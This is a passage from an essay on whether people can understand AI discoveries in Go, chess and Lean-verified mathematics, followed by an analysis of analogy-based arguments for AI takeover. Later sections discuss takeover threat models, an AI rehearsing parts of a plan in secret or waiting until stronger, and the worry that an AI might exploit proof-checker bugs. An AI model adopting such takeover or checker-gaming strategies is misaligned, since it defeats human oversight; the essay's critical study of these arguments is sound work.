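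Shin won by playing good ordinary Go. In the second game, he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that filled much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He also avoided fights, because when KataGo starts one or leaves a weak group undefended, it almost certainly has a strong continuation. Shin could not predict KataGo's moves, but he could reduce the number of places where an unexpected move would hurt him. This strategy required a head start and an opponent that had to obey the rules of Go.

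## Whether people can follow what machines discover

Go is a good test of the chimpanzee analogy because professional players now study with programs they have almost no hope of beating on equal terms. A chimpanzee learns nothing from an explanation of how a rifle works. If the gap between machines and people were like the gap between people and chimpanzees, players would likewise learn nothing from the programs' moves, however long they studied them.

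### What Go players learned

Minkyu Shin and colleagues tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (PNAS, 2023). They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better they rated the player's decision. Decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves not found in earlier recorded games, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier new moves had been.

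Go players improved fairly quickly. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how computers have changed expert play, describes a study of this by Choi and colleagues. The quality of moves stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program like AlphaGo came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

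The same review describes a natural experiment in South Korea. Go players serving in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. So the programs probably caused the improvement.

However, people can play better moves without understanding them. Since 2017, human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that people may be copying the machines. A player who memorised the openings a program plays most often would score better on Shin's measure without knowing why those openings were good. But memorising helps only until the opponent plays an unexpected move, which happens soon because there are about 250 choices at each turn. After that, the player needs some idea of what the opening was meant to achieve.

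Go players have also learned from the programs without catching up with them. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in 2017, as saying after his 3–0 loss to AlphaGo that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and says that no human has passed 3,900. Taken at face value, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600. A chimpanzee's position is much worse, because it can neither win nor learn from losing.

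### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Researchers have extracted ideas from a chess program and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for concepts that affected its choice of moves. They kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples, then chose positions that illustrated each one.

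Four top grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts, and all four improved. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may contain knowledge about chess that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

The experiment had only four players, but the way the researchers chose the concepts is a bigger limitation. They discarded any concept that a second program could not learn, which may have removed the ones that would have baffled people. The experiment shows that grandmasters could learn some concepts unique to AlphaZero, but not how many of the rest they could have learned.

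The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes the aim in terms of sets. If *M* is everything machines know and *H* is everything humans know, the researchers wanted to explore *M* − *H*, the things only machines know. Their example is Move 37. But *M* − *H* includes what people have not learned yet as well as what they could never learn. When a grandmaster learns one of AlphaZero's concepts, that concept leaves *M* − *H*, so a large *M* − *H* does not show that anything in it is unintelligible to people.

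### How a proof checker works

Mathematics is a harder test than games because a proof can be far longer and more abstract than a plan on a board. In mathematics, people can also use proof-checking programs to be sure that a result is true before anyone understands it.

A small example shows the difference. If you add up the first *n* odd numbers, you always get *n*². For instance, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One way to prove this is as follows:

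1. The formula holds for *n* = 1, since 1 = 1².
2. Suppose it holds for some number *n*. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and adding it gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)².
3. So whenever the formula holds for one number, it holds for the next, and therefore for all of them.

Anyone who can do algebra can check these lines and be certain of the result, but still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. A picture shows the connection. If *n*² dots are arranged in a square, you can make the next square by adding *n* dots along the top, *n* down one side and one in the corner. That is 2*n* + 1 dots, which is always the next odd number.

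Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics, can check the first kind of argument without anything like the picture. Someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean. Lean breaks the proof into tiny steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. This check does not depend on what any step is for. A mathematician who trusts the kernel has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

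A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. People therefore run important proofs through several checkers written by different programmers, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving what they had asked it to prove. Breitner had not seen any AI do so without being told to, but he wrote a new checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

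Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and experts spent months verifying it by hand. Anthropic reports that its model Claude later produced the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. By then mathematicians had been explaining Wiles's ideas to one another for decades. For the Riemann hypothesis, the computer check came before people understood the proof.

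### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Prime numbers become rarer in a fairly regular way as numbers get larger, and the hypothesis is important because, if true, it means the count of primes is always close to the standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

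On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He posted a four-page note but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean.

Checking it took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same evening that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled. One of the independent checkers got through the whole proof in under half an hour. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified four things:

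- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one.
- The proof is logically valid and does not depend on a bug in a checker.

The same announcement leaves explaining the proof's new ideas to future work by mathematicians.

Explaining what machines discover will be slow. Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at ten pages a day would take 68 years. Several mathematicians were unhappy. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release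 a proof that its author did not fully understand.

The proof's length is a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. Early analysis suggested that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a network of results and conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The code relies directly on only one outside library, Lean's standard one, so it has to prove everything else it uses, including theorems that specialists have known for decades. Nobody yet knows how much of the 17 million lines is new. If the new part is short, experts may be able to understand it long before anyone has read the whole proof.

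Some of the unreadable text may also be badly written. A human expert usually leaves out routine steps and says what the difficult ones are for. A machine that writes out every step with equal care can make a fairly simple argument almost impossible to follow. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years, which assumes that somebody will eventually be able to do it.

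In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede question whether this should count as a proof. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis still lacks a proof. De Toffoli and Duede are right that people still lack an explanation, but mathematicians can already use the result without one. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these now hold without the "if".

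### Results that people followed sooner

The Riemann proof was the hardest to read of several AI results that year. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked it and two other results announced at about the same time by how well people had "digested" them. The other two concern equations for fluid flow and show that a smooth flow can break down within a finite time, a breakdown called *blowup*. Alpöge had worked on both with Tristan Buckmaster, and on one of them with Matei Coiculescu too, with a great deal of help from AI.

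People could already read the proof for the Euler equations, which ignore friction within the fluid. The proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, still needed to be written up properly, but its general strategy was clear and was one that experts had expected to work. The strategy is to find an approximate solution by computer, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The Riemann proof was the least readable because it existed only in Lean.

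Two months earlier, Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved a weaker result about the Euler equations, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The strategy came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which makes the solution grow by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples that the existing flow amplifies. The AI's part of the argument had needed weeks of rewriting, but Buckmaster could then explain some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone, as Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon.

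In August 2026 Claude proved a smaller result about the zeta function after failing to settle the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and Ralph Furman then worked through it to understand what was new and how it related to earlier work. In July Alpöge had used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials. Several independent mathematicians have since verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

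People can also use AI to help them read proofs. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models, according to Torres. Models that can help find problems in a 940-page proof within hours could perhaps also help people find the main ideas in a much longer one.

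### Exotic spheres

On 4 December 2026 OpenAI completed six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A match is continuous if it makes no tears in either direction, and smooth if it also makes no sudden corners or infinitely steep slopes. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³, which matches the number line with itself continuously in both directions. Its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, so this particular match is not smooth.

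Disproving the conjecture requires ruling out every possible match, because if one fails, another might still work. Mathematicians do this with an *invariant*, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, so if it differs, no smooth match exists. OpenAI's model found *exotic spheres*, which are spaces that pass the continuous test but fail the smooth one.

The papers run to about 465 pages (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*) and contain two different arguments. The lead paper's argument uses an invariant from Khovanov homology, a tool for telling knots apart. The other argument counts solutions, known as monopoles, to certain equations from physics. The Lean proof follows the monopole argument and shows that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. It does not cover the papers' further results, including the result that there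 are infinitely many exotic spheres.

At least one expert recognised the Khovanov argument immediately. Kim Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, wrote the next day that the argument follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop as a research mathematician. It uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. These combine information about knots and surfaces in a four-dimensional space into an invariant of the whole space. Morrison joked that the argument had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and invited other people to use their AIs to write one.

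So the argument that Morrison could recognize at once was not the one that Lean had checked. Both arguments lead to the same conclusion here, but such a mismatch can mislead people. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who compared the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 with the accompanying Lean proof and found that the two did not correspond. Someone who read the written version and saw that Lean had accepted the result might think they understood why it was true, when Lean had checked a different argument. To know that a machine's explanation is right, people have to check the explanation as well as the result.

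### Sorting the cases

| Case | What people have managed so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| New Go strategies | Professionals play better after studying them | Unimagined |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Four grandmasters solved new positions after studying them | Unimagined |
| Euler and Navier–Stokes blowup | Experts can follow the strategy | Unpredicted |
| Exotic four-dimensional spheres | An expert recognised one of the two arguments within a day | Unpredicted |
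| The Riemann hypothesis | Checkers confirmed the proof in a day, but nobody has fully explained it | Unpredicted, and perhaps unimagined |

The fluid proofs and the Khovanov argument count as unpredicted because people had already proposed the general approach. The Riemann proof is harder to classify until somebody works out its strategy. It may combine known methods in a new way or contain a new kind of idea.

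None of the cases is clearly beyond human understanding. In Go and chess, people learned when they had the chance to study, which is the opposite of what the chimpanzee analogy predicts. Only the Riemann proof might still fit the prediction, and mathematicians had had about two weeks with it when OpenAI finished its Poincaré papers. Their failure to understand it in that time is very weak evidence that nobody ever will, because the proof draws on 50 years of mathematics.

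### How much the cases can show

Claude and OpenAI's models learned mostly from human writing, so it is not surprising that their proofs use human inventions such as the Langlands programme and lasagna modules. A machine that had developed its own mathematics might use ideas that people would find much harder to learn. AlphaZero is the best available test of this, because it learned chess without seeing any games played by people, and grandmasters could still learn from it. But people invented chess, the board has only 64 squares, and the grandmasters already knew AlphaZero's goal.

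They are also a long way from the superintelligence Urban imagines. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz, whom Romero quotes, compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. People might be able to follow a system that still benefits from an expert's guidance but not one that had nothing to learn from any expert. The Go programs are further ahead of people, but only at Go.

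A more serious problem is that the most opaque discoveries are the least likely to appear on any such list. In every mathematical case here, people had asked the question, often many decades earlier. The Lean community first certified that the statement of the Riemann proof was the right one, which required experts who understood the statement. If a machine proved a theorem whose statement nobody could understand, Lean would accept the proof, but nobody would know what it had proved or have any reason to announce it.

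Lean partly makes up for this by letting people verify a proof they cannot understand. Without it, mathematicians would probably have ignored 250,000 pages of unreadable text about the Riemann hypothesis, as they ignore most of the supposed proofs that arrive every year. Few other fields have anything similar. A biologist can test the predictions of a machine's incomprehensible theory, but that may take years, and a theory that looks like nonsense may never be tested. The known cases could therefore make machine discoveries seem easier to understand than they are.

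People may stop trying to understand a result once a machine has settled it, which could make machine discoveries seem less intelligible. Tao (2026) worried in early September that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. He thought the answer would have little effect on practical work such as weather forecasting, and that the problem was valuable mainly for what people might learn by solving it. Grant Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs have always been a stand-in for the real aim of improving human understanding. He wants universities to give credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result much as they have for proving one. If they don't, a result might stay opaque for decades simply because nobody's career would benefit from explaining it.

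Opaque plans would be a harder problem than opaque proofs. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without understanding it because Lean had checked it against a precise statement that experts had vetted. Nobody has written a comparably precise statement of what makes a real-world plan safe, so reviewers would have no such checker for a plan as hard to read as that proof.

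## How much weight an unnamed capability can carry

People can examine a machine's Go moves or proofs even when they cannot yet explain them, but not a capability that no one has thought of. Anyone who argues from such a capability has to rely on analogies like the three anecdotes. Philosophers have some standards for judging arguments by analogy.

### What makes an analogy a good argument

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and some have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as an example of an analogy that may give its conclusion very little support. The similarities are real, but Reid did not show that moons or rotation have anything to do with life.

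In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set such arguments out in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. Reading across a row shows a likeness between the two cases, and reading down a column shows how the features of one case depend on each other. She had three requirements:

- The source and the target share some observable properties.
- In the source, those properties have a causal connection with the feature that the argument transfers to the target.
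- Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential part of that connection.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks Hesse was on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. This was a good argument, even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods. Bartha therefore requires only some clear connection in the source, which he calls *prior association*, and a reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, which he calls *potential for generalization*. A single critical difference can defeat the argument, however many likenesses there are.

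Counting similarities can even give the wrong answer. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was a better candidate for life then because cold makes life harder.

The strongest analogies rely on a law that covers both cases. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* describes how the 19th-century engineer William Froude used small models to predict how much the waves and eddies a ship makes would slow it down. He found that the model and the ship must have the same value of

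*v* / √(*lg*),

where *v* is speed, *l* is the length of the hull and *g* is the strength of gravity. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship must therefore travel at one-fifth of the ship's speed. This part of the resistance is then 25³, or 15,625, times greater for the ship than for the model.

Nobody has an equivalent of Froude's number for minds, so we can't tell when two gaps in intelligence are the same size. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* distinguishes arguments like Froude's from weaker ones that only suggest a law might cover both cases. All three anecdotes are of the weaker kind, which can show that an idea deserves serious consideration but not that it is probably true.

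| Anecdote | Relevant likeness | Relevant difference | Why the likeness might produce the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and guns | One party is much better at planning and learning | Chimpanzees cannot follow explanations, and humans took hundreds of thousands of years to invent guns | A better planner can combine steps that the other party never considers |
| Clarke's third law | The observers lack knowledge that others have or could discover | Later societies learned from generations of experiments | Undiscovered facts make unimagined devices possible |
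| Move 37 | A machine chooses among options that experts have dismissed | Go has fixed rules, and trying a move costs almost nothing | Learning from results frees a machine from human habits |

In each row, the similarity gives some reason to expect the conclusion, so the anecdotes are better than Reid's argument. The differences mostly concern time and resources. They give little reason to doubt that undiscovered capabilities exist, but good reason to doubt that an AI would find them as easily as the anecdotes suggest.

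Textbooks also say that several analogies for the same conclusion are stronger than one. This strengthens the three anecdotes less than it might seem to, because the chimpanzee example is mainly about the size of a gap between minds, while Clarke's law is about missing knowledge. Bartha adds that the presentation of an analogical argument is "always partisan", because advocates emphasise likenesses and critics emphasise differences.

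### Four claims in one

When people cite an unnamed capability as a reason to expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity, they are usually making four claims at once:

1. Some useful capability that nobody has imagined exists.
2. A superintelligence could reach it soon.
3. It would reach it before others could respond.
4. The capability would be decisive, meaning that nobody could recover from its use.

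The anecdotes mainly support the claim that there are capabilities people cannot imagine in advance, which is hard to doubt anyway. Some have appeared in every recent century, and nobody has given a reason why this century should be the last.

A capability can exist and arrive in time without deciding the outcome. When the Romans attacked Syracuse in 213 BC, the mathematician Archimedes had built machines to defend it. Ancient historians say these included cranes that lifted the Roman ships out of the water. The astonished Romans gave up their assault. But they had a large army and plenty of time, so they blockaded the city and took it the following year, when a Roman soldier killed Archimedes.

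How soon a superintelligence could invent something new depends partly on how many experiments it would need. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to need few. They think it would use advanced simulations, get more out of existing data, design its technology with wide margins for error, and use its earliest experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but he thinks inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might still be difficult, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

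People and other AIs might also have time to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a story in which an AI called Sable overcomes every obstacle to taking over the world. Kraus sees these obstacles as chances for people to stop it. Researchers could take it as a warning when an AI starts thinking in a language they cannot follow, its developer could guard against theft of the model, and biology laboratories could tighten their security. He adds that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, and some might help people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side.

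A gradual rise in ability would give people more chances to respond. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that many agents are neither powerless nor able to take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, when people could still find and fix problems.

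Yudkowsky and Soares compare slowly improving AIs to enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once they mature, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. The comparison also fails Bartha's requirement of prior association, because the connection between dragons maturing and roasting their owners is invented. It can illustrate Yudkowsky and Soares's view without being evidence for it.

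In *More Was Possible*, a review of the same book, Clara Collier complains that the book gives only two sentences to the idea that AI will leap suddenly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review, saying that his arguments do not depend on a sudden leap. Collier disagrees, because without one, people would probably get more than one chance to learn from mistakes.

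The probability that all four claims are true is

P(exists) × P(soon, if it exists) × P(before a response, if soon) × P(decisive, if all the others hold).

The following probabilities are made up for three imaginary people who all think it 99 per cent likely that a useful unimagined capability exists.

| | Sceptic | Undecided person | Worried person |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | 99% | 99% | 99% |
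| A superintelligence could reach it soon | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| It would do so before others could respond | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| The capability would be decisive | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| All four | 1% | 12% | 72% |

They agree almost completely about what the anecdotes support, yet their totals range from 1 to 72 per cent. More stories about surprising inventions would barely change these totals. If the undecided person became certain that an unimagined capability exists, their total would rise only from 12.4 to 12.5 per cent.

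Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. To reach that figure from this argument alone, someone would need to be at least 99.5 per cent sure of each of the four claims. Yudkowsky does not rely on it alone, since he also thinks an AI could use methods people already know.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the sceptic's favour. Each probability should assume that the earlier claims are true, and someone who forgets this will choose numbers that are too low. For example, an AI that had already made an unimagined discovery very quickly would probably be harder to stop than an ordinary one.

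There may also be many unimagined capabilities, and a superintelligence would need only one. Suppose there are 50, each with a 2 per cent chance of being decisive in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. But they are unlikely to be independent, because slow experiments, for example, could delay all 50. If they all succeed or fail together, the probability is only 2 per cent.

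Even a decisive capability would not make a catastrophe certain. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne divide the argument that AI threatens humanity into two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. An unnamed capability is relevant to how powerful an AI could become, but not to what it would do with that power.

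### When an anecdote is evidence

An anecdote is evidence for a conclusion only if it is more likely to be true when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If *C* is the conclusion and *E* is the evidence, then

odds of *C* after learning *E* = odds of *C* before × P(*E* if *C* is true) / P(*E* if *C* is false).

Evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false gives no reason to change one's confidence in the claim. Chimpanzees would be ignorant of guns whether or not a superintelligence could invent decisive weapons, so their ignorance is not direct evidence that it could. It might be indirect evidence if it supported a general rule, such as that cleverer minds always find methods that weaker minds cannot imagine. But cumulative culture explains their ignorance just as well, so the example does not favour that rule over the cultural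 explanation.

Move 37 is better evidence, because before 2016 people could reasonably doubt that a program would find such a move. How strong the evidence is depends on the conclusion it is used to support. The probabilities here are also invented.

| Conclusion | Probability before | Chance of seeing a move like Move 37 if true | Chance if false | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can find good moves that experts dismiss | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
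| A superintelligence would have decisive capabilities that nobody has imagined | 10% | 90% | 80% | 11% |

Move 37 is strong evidence about games but weak evidence about decisive capabilities, because a Go program could easily find such a move even if no superintelligence could ever surprise people with a weapon.

Another difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Bayes' rule tells people how to respond to new information, but an analogy usually draws on facts they already know. Everyone who hears the chimpanzee story already knows that chimpanzees don't understand guns, so the story gives them no new information. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies instead help to decide which hypotheses are serious enough to test. Someone who had never considered that an AI might invent a new kind of weapon could reasonably start to take the idea seriously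 after hearing the story.

Anecdotes work best against a sceptic who assumes that if nobody can say how something would be done, it can't be done. One counterexample refutes that rule, and Clarke's scientist of 1890 is a good one because he could not have explained how two lumps of metal might destroy a city.

However, failing to think of a method is some evidence that none exists. Suppose someone believes there is a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence would have some way of overpowering humanity. If experts who looked for a way would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding one that existed, their failure should lower the 50 per cent to about 47. If they would have had an even chance, it should fall to 33 per cent. It is therefore fair for a sceptic to ask for a method, but the lack of an answer means little if people would probably have missed the method anyway. People have proposed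 several methods, such as engineered pandemics, so the debate is mostly about whether those would work.

Failing to name an unimagined capability, by contrast, is not evidence either way, since nobody could name one whether or not any existed.

### Why people hear so many stories of surprise

People choose which stories to retell. Suppose experts have judged a thousand new ideas, and each judgement had a 1 per cent chance of being embarrassingly wrong. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent, and it would be almost the same if the experts were wrong 30 per cent of the time. Somebody looking for a story about embarrassed experts would find one in either case, so a listener can learn almost nothing from it about how often experts are wrong.

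A case picked at random would be much more informative, because it would be 30 times as likely to be an embarrassing mistake with the higher error rate as with the lower one.

When an expected marvel doesn't arrive, the story is duller and fewer people repeat it. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter. Households still pay for their electricity, but people don't tell this as a parable about the limits of intelligence. AlphaZero rediscovered on its own many of the chess openings that people had played for centuries. This is as much a fact about superhuman game programs as Move 37 is, but far fewer people have heard of it.

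Sceptics have also made memorable mistakes. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an essay from about 2011, asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero did so in 2017. Judging all sceptics by that question would be as unfair as judging everyone who expects marvels by Strauss.

A fairer test would list the cases before anyone knows how they turn out. For example, researchers could record every problem that a laboratory gives to an AI system in a year, then count how often the system finds a method that no specialist had considered. They could also record how long each method took to find and how many experiments it needed, which the anecdotes usually leave out.

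### Whether the argument can be tested

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding an unfalsifiable theory, one that no observation could prove wrong. Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in the matter because they founded Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI models. Their essay, published on the company's website, begins by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. That interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but doesn't make it wrong.

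Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody could be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but say that a theory about how AI works should also make predictions about earlier systems. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models and then explained each new development after the fact.

Most of their essay concerns what AIs would want, but the same objection applies to unnamed capabilities. If someone answers every proposed defence by saying that the AI would use another method, no defence could count against the argument. A critic quoted in *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, says that if you cut off one road to extinction, "a new one will pop up."

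One reply in the same discussion is that evidence can make a theory more or less probable even if it can't prove the theory wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who treats falsifiability as all or nothing. Nobody can search every possibility, so the claim that some unimagined capability exists is almost impossible to refute, but it may still be true. It is much easier to gather evidence about how quickly AIs find new methods and how well people respond.

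People who expect superintelligence to be dangerous also reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the method. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It makes this point with the chess program Stockfish. A text from the Future of Life Institute develops it with an imagined time machine that looks into the future and outputs a move that leads a chess program to victory. A person watching a strong program should assign each possible next move the same probability as if the time machine were choosing. The program will sometimes choose a different move from the time machine, but the person can't tell in advance when.

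The prediction that Stockfish will win is easy to falsify, since a few losses to beginners would disprove it. But people are confident in it because Stockfish has already won so many games. A superintelligence has no record of contests with humanity, so confidence that it would win has to come from other evidence, such as how AIs perform in less and less restricted tests.

Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely, if ever, happens. In a point-by-point reply, S.K. says that no known model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing from trying. If that is right, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and a more optimistic one both predict that current AIs will make no serious attempt. The absence of an attempt then does little to decide between them, and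 the optimistic theory is as untested as theirs where the two disagree.

Collier complains more specifically that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence", because they cite facts about current AI when these help their case and rely on theory when they don't. This violates Bayes' rule, because if an AI's bad behaviour would make a theory more probable, good behaviour in the same test must make it at least slightly less probable.

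Collier also mentions Yudkowsky's earlier prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein. AI has spent years there, which counts against his expectation of a sudden leap but also shows that parts of his view are testable.

### Unknown obstacles and unknown defences

Anyone who argues that an AI could have powers nobody can name must allow that it could also face obstacles nobody can name. A plan that looks certain to work could fail because the AI lacks some piece of information, or because somebody invents a defence that nobody has yet imagined. Nobody can give an example of such an obstacle, but the same is true of an unimagined weapon.

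The essay on intelligence explosions comes close to this objection. It anticipates that people who worry about AI will say an AI that couldn't use advanced nanotechnology might use something nobody has thought of, and it answers, "But what, magic?" This is unfair, since undiscovered technology need not be magic. The essay makes a better point when it asks how a superhuman intelligence would know what it could come up with. It compares intelligence to a searchlight for things nobody knows they are missing. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also be further away, and some discoveries come from luck.

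The two kinds of unknown are not perfectly balanced. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at finding new methods, and probably also at noticing obstacles. It could choose when to act, and its opponents might not know they had anything to defend against. But people would start with nearly all the world's factories, weapons and laboratories, and might have AIs of their own.

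The AI might also have only one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people cannot safely test their methods of controlling a superintelligence, because the first serious failure would be fatal. But an AI planning to defeat humanity could not rehearse the whole plan either, and people might shut it down if it failed. It could reduce this risk by testing parts of the plan in secret or by waiting until it was much stronger.

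The economist Tyler Cowen concludes from this sort of uncertainty that people should worry less. He writes, in a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, that "no one can foresee those futures". He adds that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways things hold together, so people tend to become more pessimistic the longer they speculate. This could well bias discussions of unnamed weapons, because nobody can describe the unnamed defences that might stop them.

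Alexander calls Cowen's mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. It is equally mistaken to infer that because nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, it could certainly defeat everyone. Great uncertainty is a reason to avoid very high or very low probabilities, but it doesn't justify any particular number in between.

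Kraus thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and S.K. writes that it would be wrong to build a superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of committing genocide, even if it otherwise created a utopia. Someone who accepts this can treat unnamed capabilities as a reason for caution without claiming to know that they would be decisive.

### Danger without unimagined capabilities

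Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has a different argument that AI could defeat humanity. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do so with technology beyond anything people have, but he doesn't want his case to depend on that, so he asks what would happen if there were an enormous number of AIs that were only about as capable as people.

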